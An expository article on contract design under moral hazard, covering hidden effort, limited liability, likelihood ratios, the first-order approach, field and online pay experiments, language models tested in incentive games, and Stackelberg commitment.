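# Contract Design under Moral Hazard: Payment by Performance, Best Responses and the Stackelberg Game between Principal and Agent

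## Hidden effort and payment by results

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how agreements can bring people with conflicting interests to cooperate. One of its central problems is delegated work, where a principal ("she") wants something done and an agent ("he") does it. He bears the cost of the effort and she benefits from the result. She can see the result but not how hard he worked, and because the result depends partly on luck, it is only a rough guide to his effort. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The principal's main tool against it is a contract that sets a payment for each possible result before the agent starts work.

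*Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) begins with a website owner who hires a designer through a freelancing platform and offers him a lump sum for the finished site. The designer receives the same sum whether he spends a month on the site or an afternoon. Extra hours take effort but earn him nothing more, so if he cares only about money and effort, he will do the minimum needed to deliver a website. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*, concludes that an agent on a fixed wage will take the job and exert zero effort, and that the principal, foreseeing this, will offer a wage of zero. Under a fixed fee, any incentive to work has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from reputation, repeat business or conscience.

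The obvious alternative is to pay by results, and there is decent evidence that this changes what people do. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) cites a study of a car-glass company that moved from fixed pay to piece rates. Output per worker rose 44 percent, about half of it because the average worker produced more and the rest because more productive people chose to work there. In a field experiment at a tree-planting firm, the same switch raised productivity by more than 20 percent. In both jobs, a manager can count what each worker has done. Rasmusen's counterexample is a client who promises her barber 50 dollars "if the haircut is especially good" and 10 dollars otherwise. No court could enforce that promise, because payment can depend only on things that an outsider could check.

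### The model

The agent chooses one of $n$ actions, numbered in order of increasing cost, where action $i$ costs him $c_i \geq 0$. Each action leads randomly to one of $m$ outcomes, and $q_{ij}$ is the probability of outcome $j$ under action $i$. Outcome $j$ brings the principal a reward $r_j \geq 0$, with the outcomes numbered from worst to best. A contract is a list of payments $t = (t_1, \ldots, t_m)$, where $t_j$ is what she pays him if outcome $j$ occurs. Payments depend on the outcome because she never sees the action. The model does make the strong assumption that she knows all the costs and probabilities.

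Two averages do most of the work. The expected reward of action $i$ and the expected payment for it are

$$R_i = \sum_j q_{ij} r_j, \qquad T_i = \sum_j q_{ij} t_j.$$

The agent's payoff from action $i$ is $T_i - c_i$ and the principal's is $R_i - T_i$. The payment cancels in their sum, which is the welfare of the action, $W_i = R_i - c_i$. The contract therefore influences which action the agent takes, and so how much welfare there is to share, and it determines how the two parties share it.

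The principal moves first and offers a contract when both parties have the same information. The agent accepts or refuses. If he accepts, he takes the action with the highest $T_i - c_i$, which the principal cannot see. The outcome is then drawn at random, and the principal collects the reward and pays the agent what the contract prescribes. It is convenient to assume that the first action, staying idle, costs nothing, because then an agent who cannot be fined never does worse by accepting than by refusing.

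Throughout, we use a small example from *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026). It has three actions, which we can think of as idling, a routine job and a careful job, and three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal.

| | $r_1 = 0$ | $r_2 = 1$ | $r_3 = 7$ | Cost $c_i$ | Expected reward $R_i$ | Welfare $W_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
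| Action 1 (idle) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 (routine) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Action 3 (careful) | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The routine job yields a reward of 1 or 7 with equal probability, so $R_2 = 4$. The careful job, action 3, has expected reward $1/6 \cdot 1 + 5/6 \cdot 7 = 6$. Moving from routine to careful work adds 2 to the expected reward and only 1 to the agent's cost, so careful work gives the largest surplus. If the principal could observe the agent's action, she would pay 2 for action 3 and nothing for any other action, and keep 4.

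The principal cannot observe the agent's action. If she instead pays a flat 2, the agent's payoffs from the three actions are 2, 1 and 0, so he idles and she loses 2. Holmström (2016) remarks in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* that a fixed payment is the best way to get low effort, but the principal seldom wants low effort. Now take the contract $(0, 1, 3)$. If the agent does the routine job, his expected payment is $T_2 = 1/2 \cdot 1 + 1/2 \cdot 3 = 2$, of which he keeps 1 after his cost. The principal keeps $4 - 2 = 2$, and the two payoffs add up to the welfare of 3.

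### Limited liability and selling the project

The model assumes that both parties are risk neutral: they care only about average payoffs, so they value a coin toss between 0 and 6 the same as a certain 3. It also assumes limited liability, which means that payments go only from the principal to the agent, so $t_j \geq 0$ for every outcome $j$. Without limited liability, hidden effort would pose no problem when the agent is risk neutral.

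To see why, let the principal sell the project. The largest welfare in the example is 4, so she asks the agent for 4 and lets him keep whatever the project brings in. As a contract this is $t_j = r_j - 4$, or $(-4, -3, 3)$: he owes her 4 after the worst outcome, owes her 3 after the middle one, and receives 3 after the best. His payoffs are

- $0 - 4 - 0 = -4$ if he idles,
- $4 - 4 - 1 = -1$ if he does the routine job,
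- $6 - 4 - 2 = 0$ if he does the careful job.

The agent does the careful job and breaks even. The principal gets 4 whatever the outcome, the same as if she had supervised his work. This result does not depend on the particular numbers. If $W$ is the largest welfare any action offers and the payments are $r_j - W$, the agent's payoff from action $i$ is $W_i - W$, so maximizing his own payoff also maximizes welfare. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral agent, and the Academy describes the same arrangement as a franchise, in which the agent pays a fixed fee and keeps the proceeds.

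Most people who hire a freelancer cannot do this, and the example shows why. With probability 1/6, the careful agent gets the middle outcome and hands over 3, after already spending 2 on effort. Rasmusen points out that an agent offered "selling the store" may not have the money and may dislike the risk. He says Broadway producers go to investors for these two reasons.

Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, solve the case of two effort levels and two outcomes, and putting numbers into their formulas shows how much the ban on fines costs the principal. Suppose effort costs the agent 1 and raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 3/4. To induce effort, the principal must pay at least 2 more for success than for failure, since the extra 1/2 chance of earning that difference has to cover the cost of 1. If fines are possible, she can pay him 3/2 for success and fine him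 1/2 for failure. His expected payment is then $3/4 \cdot 3/2 - 1/4 \cdot 1/2 = 1$, exactly his cost. If fines are impossible, her least expensive option is to pay 2 for success and 0 for failure, which averages 3/2. The additional 1/2 is the agent's rent, the expected payment he keeps above his cost. The rent falls one for one with any sum he can forfeit, and disappears once he can forfeit 1/2.

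The rent also prevents some worthwhile effort. Suppose success is worth $S$ to the principal and failure is worth nothing. Effort raises the expected reward by $S/2$ and costs the agent 1, so it is worthwhile whenever $S$ is above 2. But the principal has to pay 3/2 for it, so she wants it only if $S$ is at least 3. When $S$ is between 2 and 3, she prefers to pay nothing and accept a 1/4 chance of success, although both could be better off if the agent had a little money to pay up front.

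Most of the older literature allows fines but assumes that the agent is risk averse. He therefore demands a premium for carrying risk, and the principal has to weigh incentives against insurance. Under either risk aversion or limited liability, selling the project to the agent is no longer a costless fix. Limited liability has the practical advantage that every payoff remains a weighted sum of the payments.

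### What an outcome is evidence of

Hidden effort does not hurt the principal if output reveals it. In Rasmusen's example, output depends on effort alone, so the principal can pay only for the output that the right effort would produce and do as well as if effort were observable. This can also work when output is partly random. In Holmström's example, output equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1, so output can fall below the intended effort only if the agent slacked. A harsh enough penalty for such low output deters slacking, and an agent who makes the intended effort never incurs it.

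In the running example, outcome 1 occurs only if the agent idles, so it proves that he did. Under limited liability, however, the principal can punish him only by paying him nothing. Routine and careful work can each lead to outcome 2 or 3, so neither outcome proves which the agent chose.

They are still evidence. The likelihood ratio of an outcome is its probability under one action divided by its probability under another. For careful against routine work it is

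$$\frac{q_{32}}{q_{22}} = \frac{1/6}{1/2} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \frac{q_{33}}{q_{23}} = \frac{5/6}{1/2} = \frac{5}{3}.$$

Someone who thought the two actions equally likely beforehand would put the chance of careful work at 5/8 after seeing outcome 3 and at 1/4 after outcome 2.

Holmström analyses a risk-averse agent with two possible actions and finds that the best contract depends on the outcome only through the ratio of its probability under high effort to its probability under low effort. The principal pays a bonus where this ratio is above 1 and cuts the pay where it is below. He calls this surprising, and it is, because the principal already knows which action her contract will induce and has nothing left to infer from the outcome. The ratio matters because it determines how a promised payment affects the agent's incentives before the agent acts. A promise of 1 on outcome 3 has an expected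 value of 5/6 for a careful agent and 1/2 for a routine one, so it encourages care. The same promise on outcome 2 has an expected value of 1/6 for the careful agent and 1/2 for the routine one, so it discourages care.

In the example the better outcome is also the better evidence of effort. The monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) is the assumption that this always holds: for any two actions, the probability of an outcome under the costlier one, divided by its probability under the cheaper one, rises with the outcome. Zeros make the division awkward (outcome 1 gives 0/0 for actions 3 and 2), so it is safer to cross-multiply, as Rasmusen does. For a costlier action $i'$ and a cheaper action $i$, and a better outcome $j'$ and a worse outcome $j$, the condition becomes

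$$q_{i'j'}\, q_{ij} \geq q_{i'j}\, q_{ij'}.$$

Rasmusen writes the condition with a strict inequality, which the zeros in the table would violate, but the example satisfies the weak form used here. For actions 3 and 2 and outcomes 3 and 2, for example, the left side is 5/12 and the right side is 1/12.

MLRP is a stronger condition than effort making good results more likely. Suppose low effort yields 10 or 12 with equal chance and high effort yields 11 or 13. High effort makes reaching any given level at least as likely, which is called first-order stochastic dominance. Yet a result of 12 proves low effort and a result of 11 proves high effort, so MLRP fails. Rasmusen's Broadway Game shows how such a reversal can affect pay. A show flops half the time and brings in −100 whether or not the producer embezzles. If it succeeds, it brings in 500, or only 100 if he embezzled. Revenue of 100 is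 therefore proof of theft, while −100 is no evidence either way. The best contract pays the producer 100 if revenue is −100 or 500 and imposes a ruinous penalty if it is 100, so he does better after a loss than after a modest profit.

Even where MLRP holds, hidden effort can substantially reduce welfare. In *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*, Balmaceda, Balceiro and Correa compare the best attainable welfare with the welfare under the contract the principal prefers, given limited liability. In the worst case, the ratio of the first to the second equals the number of effort levels. With three effort levels, up to two thirds of the attainable welfare can therefore be lost, though this worst-case bound does not predict the loss in a typical case.

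### Neighbouring problems and early history

Moral hazard is a problem of hidden action, not hidden type. In Rasmusen's example of an employer and a worker, the problem is moral hazard if the employer knows the worker's ability but not his effort. It is adverse selection if the worker knows his ability from the start and the employer does not, so she has to get him to reveal it. In both cases the uninformed party moves first and sets the terms. In persuasion the informed party moves first, as when an attorney who knows whether her client is guilty decides how to present the case to a judge who does not.

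Adam Smith complained that sharecropping gave tenants too little reason to improve the land. The modern model took shape in the 1970s. In *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), Stephen Ross wrote the agent's act as a function of the fee schedule and had the principal choose the schedule taking that function into account. James Mirrlees gave the problem much of its present form in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, written in 1975 but not published until 1999. He treated the agent as choosing a probability distribution over results, such as a row of the table above. He also showed that replacing the agent's choice with its first-order condition does not always solve the problem, because that condition can hold at actions the agent would not choose.

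Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) showed that basing a contract on any additional information about the agent's action, as well as on the payoff, can make both parties better off, however imperfect that information is. It excluded risk-neutral agents because the problem could be avoided for them. Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts* returned to risk-neutral agents but capped the penalty that the principal can impose. Grossman and Hart's *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (1983) avoided a difficulty that Mirrlees had found by fixing an action and then looking for the best way to bring it about. This smaller task is a convex programming problem, which can be solved by reliable methods. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics for their work on contracts.

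Computer scientists took up the subject later, largely because so much contracting had moved online. One of Dütting and colleagues' motivating examples is an AI agent that writes a brand's marketing campaign. Providers usually charge for such work by subscription or by the token (the small unit of text that a model reads or writes), and neither price depends on whether the campaign succeeds.

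## How the agent answers a contract

Any action that gives the agent the highest $T_i - c_i$ is a best response to the contract. Several actions can tie for the top, so the theory works with the best-response set,

$$A^*(t) = \arg\max_i \,(T_i - c_i).$$

An action is incentive compatible under the contract $t$ if it belongs to this set. It is individually rational if $T_i - c_i \geq 0$, meaning that the agent is no worse off taking it than refusing the contract.

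The contract $(0, 1, 3)$ in the running example shows the difference. As before, the routine job leaves the agent 1 after his cost, and idling leaves him 0. The careful job pays $1/6 \cdot 1 + 5/6 \cdot 3 = 8/3$ on average and costs him 2, which leaves 2/3. He therefore takes action 2, the routine job. Careful work is individually rational because 2/3 is more than 0, but it is not incentive compatible because 2/3 is less than the 1 he gets from routine work.

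Moving from routine to careful work raises his expected payment by

$$T_3 - T_2 = \left(\tfrac16 - \tfrac12\right) t_2 + \left(\tfrac56 - \tfrac12\right) t_3 = \tfrac13\,(t_3 - t_2)$$

and costs him 1 more. He prefers careful to routine work only if the best outcome pays at least 3 more than the middle one, and in this contract the gap is 2. Only the gap matters here. If the principal added 10 to every payment, all three of his payoffs would rise by 10 and he would still choose the routine job.

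Dütting and colleagues assume that the agent has an action that costs him nothing, which guarantees him a profit of at least 0. A best response earns him at least as much, so every incentive-compatible action is also individually rational, and the principal only has to check incentive compatibility. This shortcut no longer works if the agent has a better option elsewhere. If another client would leave him with a profit of 1, the contract has to give him at least 1, which the free action does not guarantee.

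### How the response changes with the agent's share

Suppose the principal pays the agent a fixed share $\alpha$ of her reward, so that $t_j = \alpha r_j$. This is a linear contract, whose merits come later; here it is useful because a single number describes it. The agent's payoff from action $i$ is $\alpha R_i - c_i$, which in the example gives

- 0 for idling,
- $4\alpha - 1$ for the routine job,
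- $6\alpha - 2$ for the careful job.

These are three straight lines when plotted against $\alpha$. Each starts at minus the cost of the action and has a slope equal to the action's expected reward. The agent picks the action with the highest line at each share, so his payoff is the upper envelope of the three. The routine line crosses zero at $\alpha = 1/4$ and the careful line overtakes it at $\alpha = 1/2$, so he idles below 1/4, does the routine job between 1/4 and 1/2, and works carefully above 1/2. Careful work starts to beat idling at a share of 1/3, but routine work is more profitable than either at that share.

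| Share $\alpha$ | Idle | Routine | Careful | He chooses | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | idle | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | routine | 2.8 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | routine | 2.2 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | careful | 2.7 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | careful | 1.2 |

The agent's own payoff never jumps, because at a switching point the old action and the new one are worth the same to him. The principal's payoff, $(1-\alpha)R_i$, does jump. Between switching points a higher share buys her nothing and she simply gives more away. At a switching point her expected reward leaps from 0 to 4, or from 4 to 6. With a share of 0.49 she keeps 2.04, and with 0.51 she keeps 2.94. (What he does at exactly 1/4 or 1/2, where two actions tie, is a question for a later section.)

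This makes the principal's payoff sensitive to small mistakes. Suppose she offers the agent exactly half, expecting careful work, but the careful job costs him 2.02 instead of 2. The switching point is then 0.51, so he does the routine job, and a one percent error in one cost reduces her payoff by a third, from 3 to 2.

The direction of the response, at least, is safe. Suppose the agent chooses action $i$ at share $\alpha$ and action $k$ at a higher share $\alpha'$. Then

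$$\alpha R_i - c_i \geq \alpha R_k - c_k \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha' R_k - c_k \geq \alpha' R_i - c_i.$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the costs leaves $(\alpha' - \alpha)(R_k - R_i) \geq 0$, so $R_k \geq R_i$. A larger share never leads the agent to an action with a lower expected reward. How much the expected reward rises depends entirely on the costs, and the theory includes no general result about them.

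### When effort is continuous

Often effort is closer to a dial than to a list of three jobs: hours worked, or the amount of computation spent on an answer. Incentive compatibility then requires the chosen effort to beat infinitely many alternatives. The usual way around this is the first-order approach, which replaces all those comparisons with one equation. If $T(a)$ is the expected payment at effort $a$ and $c(a)$ the cost, the equation is

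$$T'(a) - c'(a) = 0,$$

which means that a little more effort would earn the agent just what it costs him. The principal then looks for the best contract among those that satisfy the equation at the effort she wants.

A small example bears out Mirrlees's objection that this equation can hold at an effort the agent would not choose. Let effort run from 0 to 1, let the chance of success be $3a^2 - 2a^3$, and let effort cost $36a$. The first bit of effort does almost nothing for the chance of success and the middle stretch does most of the work, as with a bridge that is no use until it nearly reaches the other side. The principal pays 27 for success. The agent's payoff is

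$$27\,(3a^2 - 2a^3) - 36a,$$

and its slope is zero at $a = 1/3$ and at $a = 2/3$. At 1/3 his payoff is −5, the bottom of a valley. At 2/3 it is −4, which is a peak, but a peak below sea level. He does best by idling, for 0.

Individual rationality rules out an effort of 2/3 here, but it would not if the principal added a flat payment of 4. The agent's payoff at 2/3 would then be 0, so that effort would satisfy both the first-order condition and individual rationality. A principal who checked only those two conditions would expect a success rate of 20/27. The agent would instead exert no effort, collect the 4 and never succeed.

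William Rogerson gave conditions in 1985 under which this cannot happen. Write $F_j(a)$ for the probability of getting outcome $j$ or something worse. The expected payment can be rearranged as

$$T(a) = t_m - \sum_{j<m} (t_{j+1} - t_j)\,F_j(a).$$

If payments rise with the outcome, each bracket is positive. If each $F_j$ is also convex in $a$, meaning that extra effort reduces the chance of a bad result by less and less, then $T(a)$ is concave. Subtracting a cost that grows at a steady or increasing rate keeps the payoff concave, so any effort that satisfies the first-order condition is optimal.

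Rogerson's two conditions are convexity of the distribution function and MLRP. MLRP ensures that payments rise with the outcome. As in Holmström's analysis of the risk-averse agent, the best contract pays more where the likelihood ratio is higher, and under MLRP the ratio is higher for better outcomes. (The same rearrangement works for a risk-averse agent if his utility from each payment replaces the payment.) MLRP alone is not enough, since the bridge example satisfies it, with success always more likely at higher effort, but fails convexity at low effort.

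Convexity is a strong assumption, and it fails in one of the most ordinary cases, where output is effort plus bell-shaped noise. Ian Jewitt's 1988 alternative requires only that the area under the distribution function, up to any point, be convex in effort, and that average output not rise faster as effort increases. Effort plus noise meets both conditions. But Jewitt also needs the agent's utility from his pay to be concave in output, which rules out threshold contracts, where pay jumps at a set level of output. Ensuring this concavity takes further assumptions about the likelihood ratio and the agent's attitude to risk.

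Threshold contracts are common, and they can make the first-order approach fail in another way. *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (Jiang, 2025) gives an example in which output is effort plus a random amount that is never negative and averages 1. Effort costs $a^2/2$, and the agent can get 1 elsewhere. The principal pays 3/2 if output reaches 1. Effort of 1 guarantees the bonus, so more effort adds cost without raising the agent's pay, while less effort puts the bonus at risk. His payoff rises with a slope of 1/2 just before that point and falls with a slope of −1 just after it. The optimum is at a kink where the slope is never zero, so the first-order approach excludes the contract. The approach leads instead to a linear contract with a share of about 0.73, which earns the principal 0.464. The threshold contract earns her 0.5, the most she can get. Jiang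 notes that studies of sales pay have used the first-order approach in this kind of model to compare commissions with bonuses.

An agent's response can also combine smooth changes in effort with abrupt switches. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) model an agent who chooses both a language model and how much effort to spend with it, such as a budget of tokens. Quality rises with effort and then levels off, so the agent has a single best effort for each model. He then compares the best he can do with each, and switches models when his share of the reward passes a certain threshold. Sreenivas and Larson calibrated this on pairs of open-weight models and two question-answering benchmarks, one of them in mathematics. Simulated principals and agents who learned by trial and error ended up close to the predicted strategies. Because the simulated agents pursued only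 their payoff, this result supports the calculation more than the assumptions about what motivates agents.

### How people respond to pay

Real agents may miscalculate, or care about things that are not in the model. We can start with Safelite, the car-glass company from the previous section and the largest installer of car glass in the United States. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) uses monthly records for 3,707 of its installers over 19 months. During 1994 and 1995, new management moved the installers in stages from an hourly wage to about 20 dollars per window. A guarantee of roughly 11 dollars an hour protected anyone whose piece-rate earnings fell short.

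Installers on the hourly wage fitted 2.69 windows per day and those on piece rates 3.23. Because demand for windscreens varies with the weather and much else, Lazear adjusted for month and year and put the overall gain at 36 percent. Comparing each installer only with himself, the gain was 20 percent, and this is the part that bears on best responses, since it leaves out changes in who worked there. (The 44 percent in the previous section comes from the published version of Lazear's study. The difference is probably mostly arithmetic: the 36 percent is a difference in logarithms, which converts to about 43 percent.)

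An installer far below the guaranteed level earns nothing extra for one more window, so he should work as before, while a fast installer should speed up. Output should therefore become more spread out, and its standard deviation did rise, from 1.41 to 1.58 windows a day.

Output rose, as the theory predicts, and a 20 percent gain from the same worker is large. But Safelite did not assign installers to pay schemes at random, and its new managers were making other changes at the time. Safelite could also count windows by computer, so effort was less hidden than in most cases the theory addresses. The hourly workers put in some effort, although the simplest model predicts none under a fixed wage. Lazear points out that an hourly wage normally comes with a minimum standard, and workers who miss it lose their jobs.

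*What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) provides a cleaner test. DellaVigna and Pope recruited 9,861 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For ten minutes the workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys, scoring a point for each pair. Everyone got a dollar for taking part, and each worker was also randomly assigned one of 18 incentive schemes. DellaVigna and Pope then took a simple model in which a worker weighs pay and a little intrinsic motivation against the rising cost of effort. They fitted it to the results from three of the piece rates and used it to predict effort under the other two.

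| Piece rate per 100 points | Average points | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,521 | (used to fit) |
| 0.1 cents | 1,883 | 1,893 |
| 1 cent | 2,029 | (used to fit) |
| 4 cents | 2,132 | 2,116 |
| 10 cents | 2,175 | (used to fit) |

The predictions are very accurate, particularly at 0.1 cents. About 35 percent of the 208 researchers who made forecasts had expected so small a payment to yield less effort than no payment at all.

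Effort also responds much more to some pay increases than to others. Raising pay from nothing to a tenth of a cent increased effort by 24 percent, but raising it from 1 cent to 10 cents increased effort by only 7 percent. That last step is a poor bargain for the principal, who pays about 1.90 dollars more per worker for 146 more points. People can press keys only so fast, so the task may explain much of the weak response at higher pay.

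Other schemes in the experiment tested particular parts of the model. A flat gift of 40 cents should not affect effort, and it had little effect, with an average of 1,602 points. A bonus of 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points should make people stop around 2,000, and many did, with effort dropping in the last three minutes. The results fit the assumption of risk neutrality less well. A 1 percent chance of a dollar per 100 points is worth the same on average as a certain cent, but workers averaged 1,896 points when offered the chance and 2,029 when offered the certain cent. Workers who earned money for the Red Cross instead of themselves scored about 1,910 whether the charity received 1 cent or 10. They apparently cared about giving but not about how much they gave, which is hard to reconcile with maximizing any payoff that depends on the amount.

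Key pressing varies only in quantity, but most paid work also varies in quality. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk in 2009, in which workers put images in order or found words among jumbled letters. Higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, in which people who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate motivated them no more than the lower one. However, a quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

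These findings need not contradict the theory. When pay attaches to each finished item, extra care takes time and earns nothing, so an agent who best-responds will skimp on it. Paying for quality is a sharper test. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, ran randomized experiments on the same platform and found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks but not on others. This is roughly what one would expect, because if trying harder barely changes the probability of a good result, the two rows of the table are nearly the same and a bonus gives the agent little reason to try harder. Paying for quality also requires someone who can judge the work, and *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments Using Crowdsourced Online Samples* cautions that the studies in which pay improved performance all had objective criteria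 for checking it.

Fairness is harder to reconcile with the assumption. *Algorithmic Fair Contracts* (2025) cites an experiment by Ernst Fehr and colleagues in which bonus contracts could outperform standard incentive contracts when agents cared about fairness. The bonus was a promise that the principal was free to break, like the 50 dollars for the barber's especially good haircut. A purely self-interested agent would ignore such a promise, but enough people trusted it, and enough principals paid, for it to work.

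### Language models as agents

Dütting and colleagues suggest in their longer survey that it may be reasonable to treat programmed AI agents, unlike humans, as "hyper-rational". The evidence on language models is mixed. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tested language models on standard economic games in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They found that GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, came closer to maximizing its payoff.

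Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game around effort itself. Each agent can do a small job for a sure reward of 0.35, or give that up and pay a further cost $k$ to uncover a hazard that threatens someone else. Uncovering it makes the team succeed. In the most controlled version a script plays the partner, and an agent with a share $\alpha$ of the team's reward gains $\alpha$ from success. A self-interested agent should therefore make the effort if

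$$\alpha \geq 0.35 + k.$$

This is again an upper envelope of two lines with one switching point. Malenfant put each model through 3,015 decisions at nine costs and located the share at which it began to make the effort more than half the time. This share differed from the predicted one by an average of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never made the effort when the payoff from it was 0.05 below that of the safe job, and always did when it was 0.05 above. No experiment with people comes near this precision, but people seldom see their payoffs written out as a formula.

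Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, did not switch at all and made the effort more than half the time at every share tested. Fable made it in 97.9 percent of the cases where it stood to lose by doing so. It answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so it had not misread them, and in its written reasoning it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. Opus, though accurate around the switching point, made the unprofitable effort 46.3 percent of the time.

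An agent who works without being paid would help a principal, but in the full game, where another copy of the model takes the partner's place, Fable's effort fell from 55.6 percent when effort was free to 5.6 percent at a cost of 0.15. At about that cost, a self-interested player whose partner makes the effort no longer gains by making it too, although the pair would still have gained from it at any cost below 0.30. A principal who had watched Fable in one version of the game would have badly mispredicted its effort in the other.

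## The principal's commitment as the first move of a Stackelberg game

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before choosing his own. Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the idea in 1934 to describe two firms that sell the same product. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's older model, the two firms choose their quantities simultaneously. Stackelberg argued that a firm gains if it can commit to its quantity first.

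Suppose production is free and the market price is 12 minus the two firms' total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm commits to producing 6, the other's best response is 3. The price falls to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. The leader needs the commitment because 6 is not its best response to 3. Once the follower has settled on 3, the leader would rather produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. A follower that expected the leader to cut back would produce more than 3, and this reasoning eventually leads both firms back to 4.

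Contract design has the same structure. The principal commits to a list of payments, and the agent sees it and chooses an action. Her problem is

$$\max_{t \geq 0}\; R_{i} - T_{i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad i \in A^*(t).$$

Mathematicians call the principal's problem bilevel because the agent's own maximization is a constraint on hers. This constraint is called incentive compatibility, and the actions that satisfy it depend on the contract.

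The way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts with whoever moves last. Suppose the principal pays a bonus of $x$ for the best outcome in the running example and nothing for the other two. The agent's payoff is 0 if he idles, $x/2 - 1$ from routine work and $5x/6 - 2$ from careful work. He therefore idles if the bonus is below 2, does the routine job if it is between 2 and 3, and works carefully if it is above 3. Knowing this, the principal only has to compare the smallest bonus for each job. A bonus of 2 leaves her $4 - 1 = 3$ and a bonus of 3 leaves her $6 - 5/2 = 3.5$, so she offers $(0, 0, 3)$ and the agent keeps 0.5. (At exactly 3 he is indifferent between the two jobs. We assume for now that he picks careful work, which an extra cent would ensure. The strong and weak versions of Stackelberg equilibrium differ on such ties, and a later section compares them.)

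The principal cannot earn more with any other kind of contract. If the agent does routine work, she earns at most its welfare of 3. Careful work requires the gap of 3 between $t_3$ and $t_2$ found earlier, so she must pay at least $5/6 \cdot 3 = 5/2$ on average.

Backward induction also rules out bluffing by the agent. He might announce that he will idle unless the bonus is 6. If the principal believed him, she would agree, since she would still keep 1. But once she has offered the contract $(0, 0, 3)$, carrying out the threat would leave him 0.5 worse off. He could make the threat credible only by committing himself to it first, which would make him the leader.

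### What the commitment is worth

Now suppose the principal decides what to pay after seeing the outcome. If the agent worked carefully and the best outcome occurred, she has 7 and has promised him 3, but paying him will not change the effort he has already made. If she cares only about money and nothing forces her to pay, she keeps the 3. The agent foresees this and idles. Her payoff falls from 3.5 to 0 and his from 0.5 to 0.

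In the duopoly, the leader's commitment cut the follower's profit from 16 to 9. Here the principal's commitment benefits both parties, so the agent has as much reason as the principal to want it to be binding.

The agent also has to see the contract before he acts. If the contract were binding but the agent had to choose his effort without reading it, the principal would promise no payment for good outcomes, because the promise could not affect his choice. He would expect this and idle, and both would again get 0.

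Commitment can also be partial. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study a leader who can commit to a set of moves but not to a particular one. If the available sets divide her options into intervals, her payoff lies between what she would earn with no commitment and with full commitment. With other sets, she can earn less than the lowest payoff she could get without commitment.

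In the interval case, suppose the principal can bind herself only to a range for the bonus: below 2, from 2 up to 4, or at least 4. Whatever range she picks, she will later pay the least it allows. The middle range amounts to a bonus of 2, which gets her routine work and a payoff of 3. The top range amounts to a bonus of 4, which gets her careful work and a payoff of $6 - 10/3$, or about 2.67. She picks the middle range and does a little worse than with full commitment. A binding minimum of 3 would be as good as an exact promise, but a binding maximum would not help her.

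### Payments compared with strategies

In most Stackelberg games, the leader commits to how she will act rather than to what she will pay. She may also commit to a mixed strategy, choosing at random with announced probabilities. In the following game, the leader picks the row and the follower picks the column, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
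| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. Without commitment she plays Up, he plays Left and she gets 1. If she commits to Down, he plays Right and she gets 2. If she commits to tossing a fair coin between Up and Down, Left and Right are equally good for him, and if he then chooses Right, which is better for her, she gets 2.5 on average. She has to follow the result of the toss, although she would always prefer to play Up.

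A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. She can always commit to her strategy from that equilibrium, and if the follower breaks ties in her favor, his best response gives her at least her equilibrium payoff. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved a stronger result that also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither wants to disobey.

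Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) describes how to find the best commitment, using a method that goes back to Conitzer and Sandholm in 2006 and to von Stengel and Zamir. For each of the follower's actions, the method finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make that action a best response. It then selects the best of these strategies for the leader. The conditions are linear in the probabilities, so each search is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Conitzer and Korzhyk later merged these programs into one in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*. The same approach finds optimal contracts, with payments in place of probabilities.

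A mixed strategy changes how often the follower faces each row of the payoff table but not the payoffs in it, so it can never get him to choose an action that another action beats in every row. Unpaid work is such an action, since idling is always better for him. A contract does change his payoffs, and everything it adds to them comes out of the principal's.

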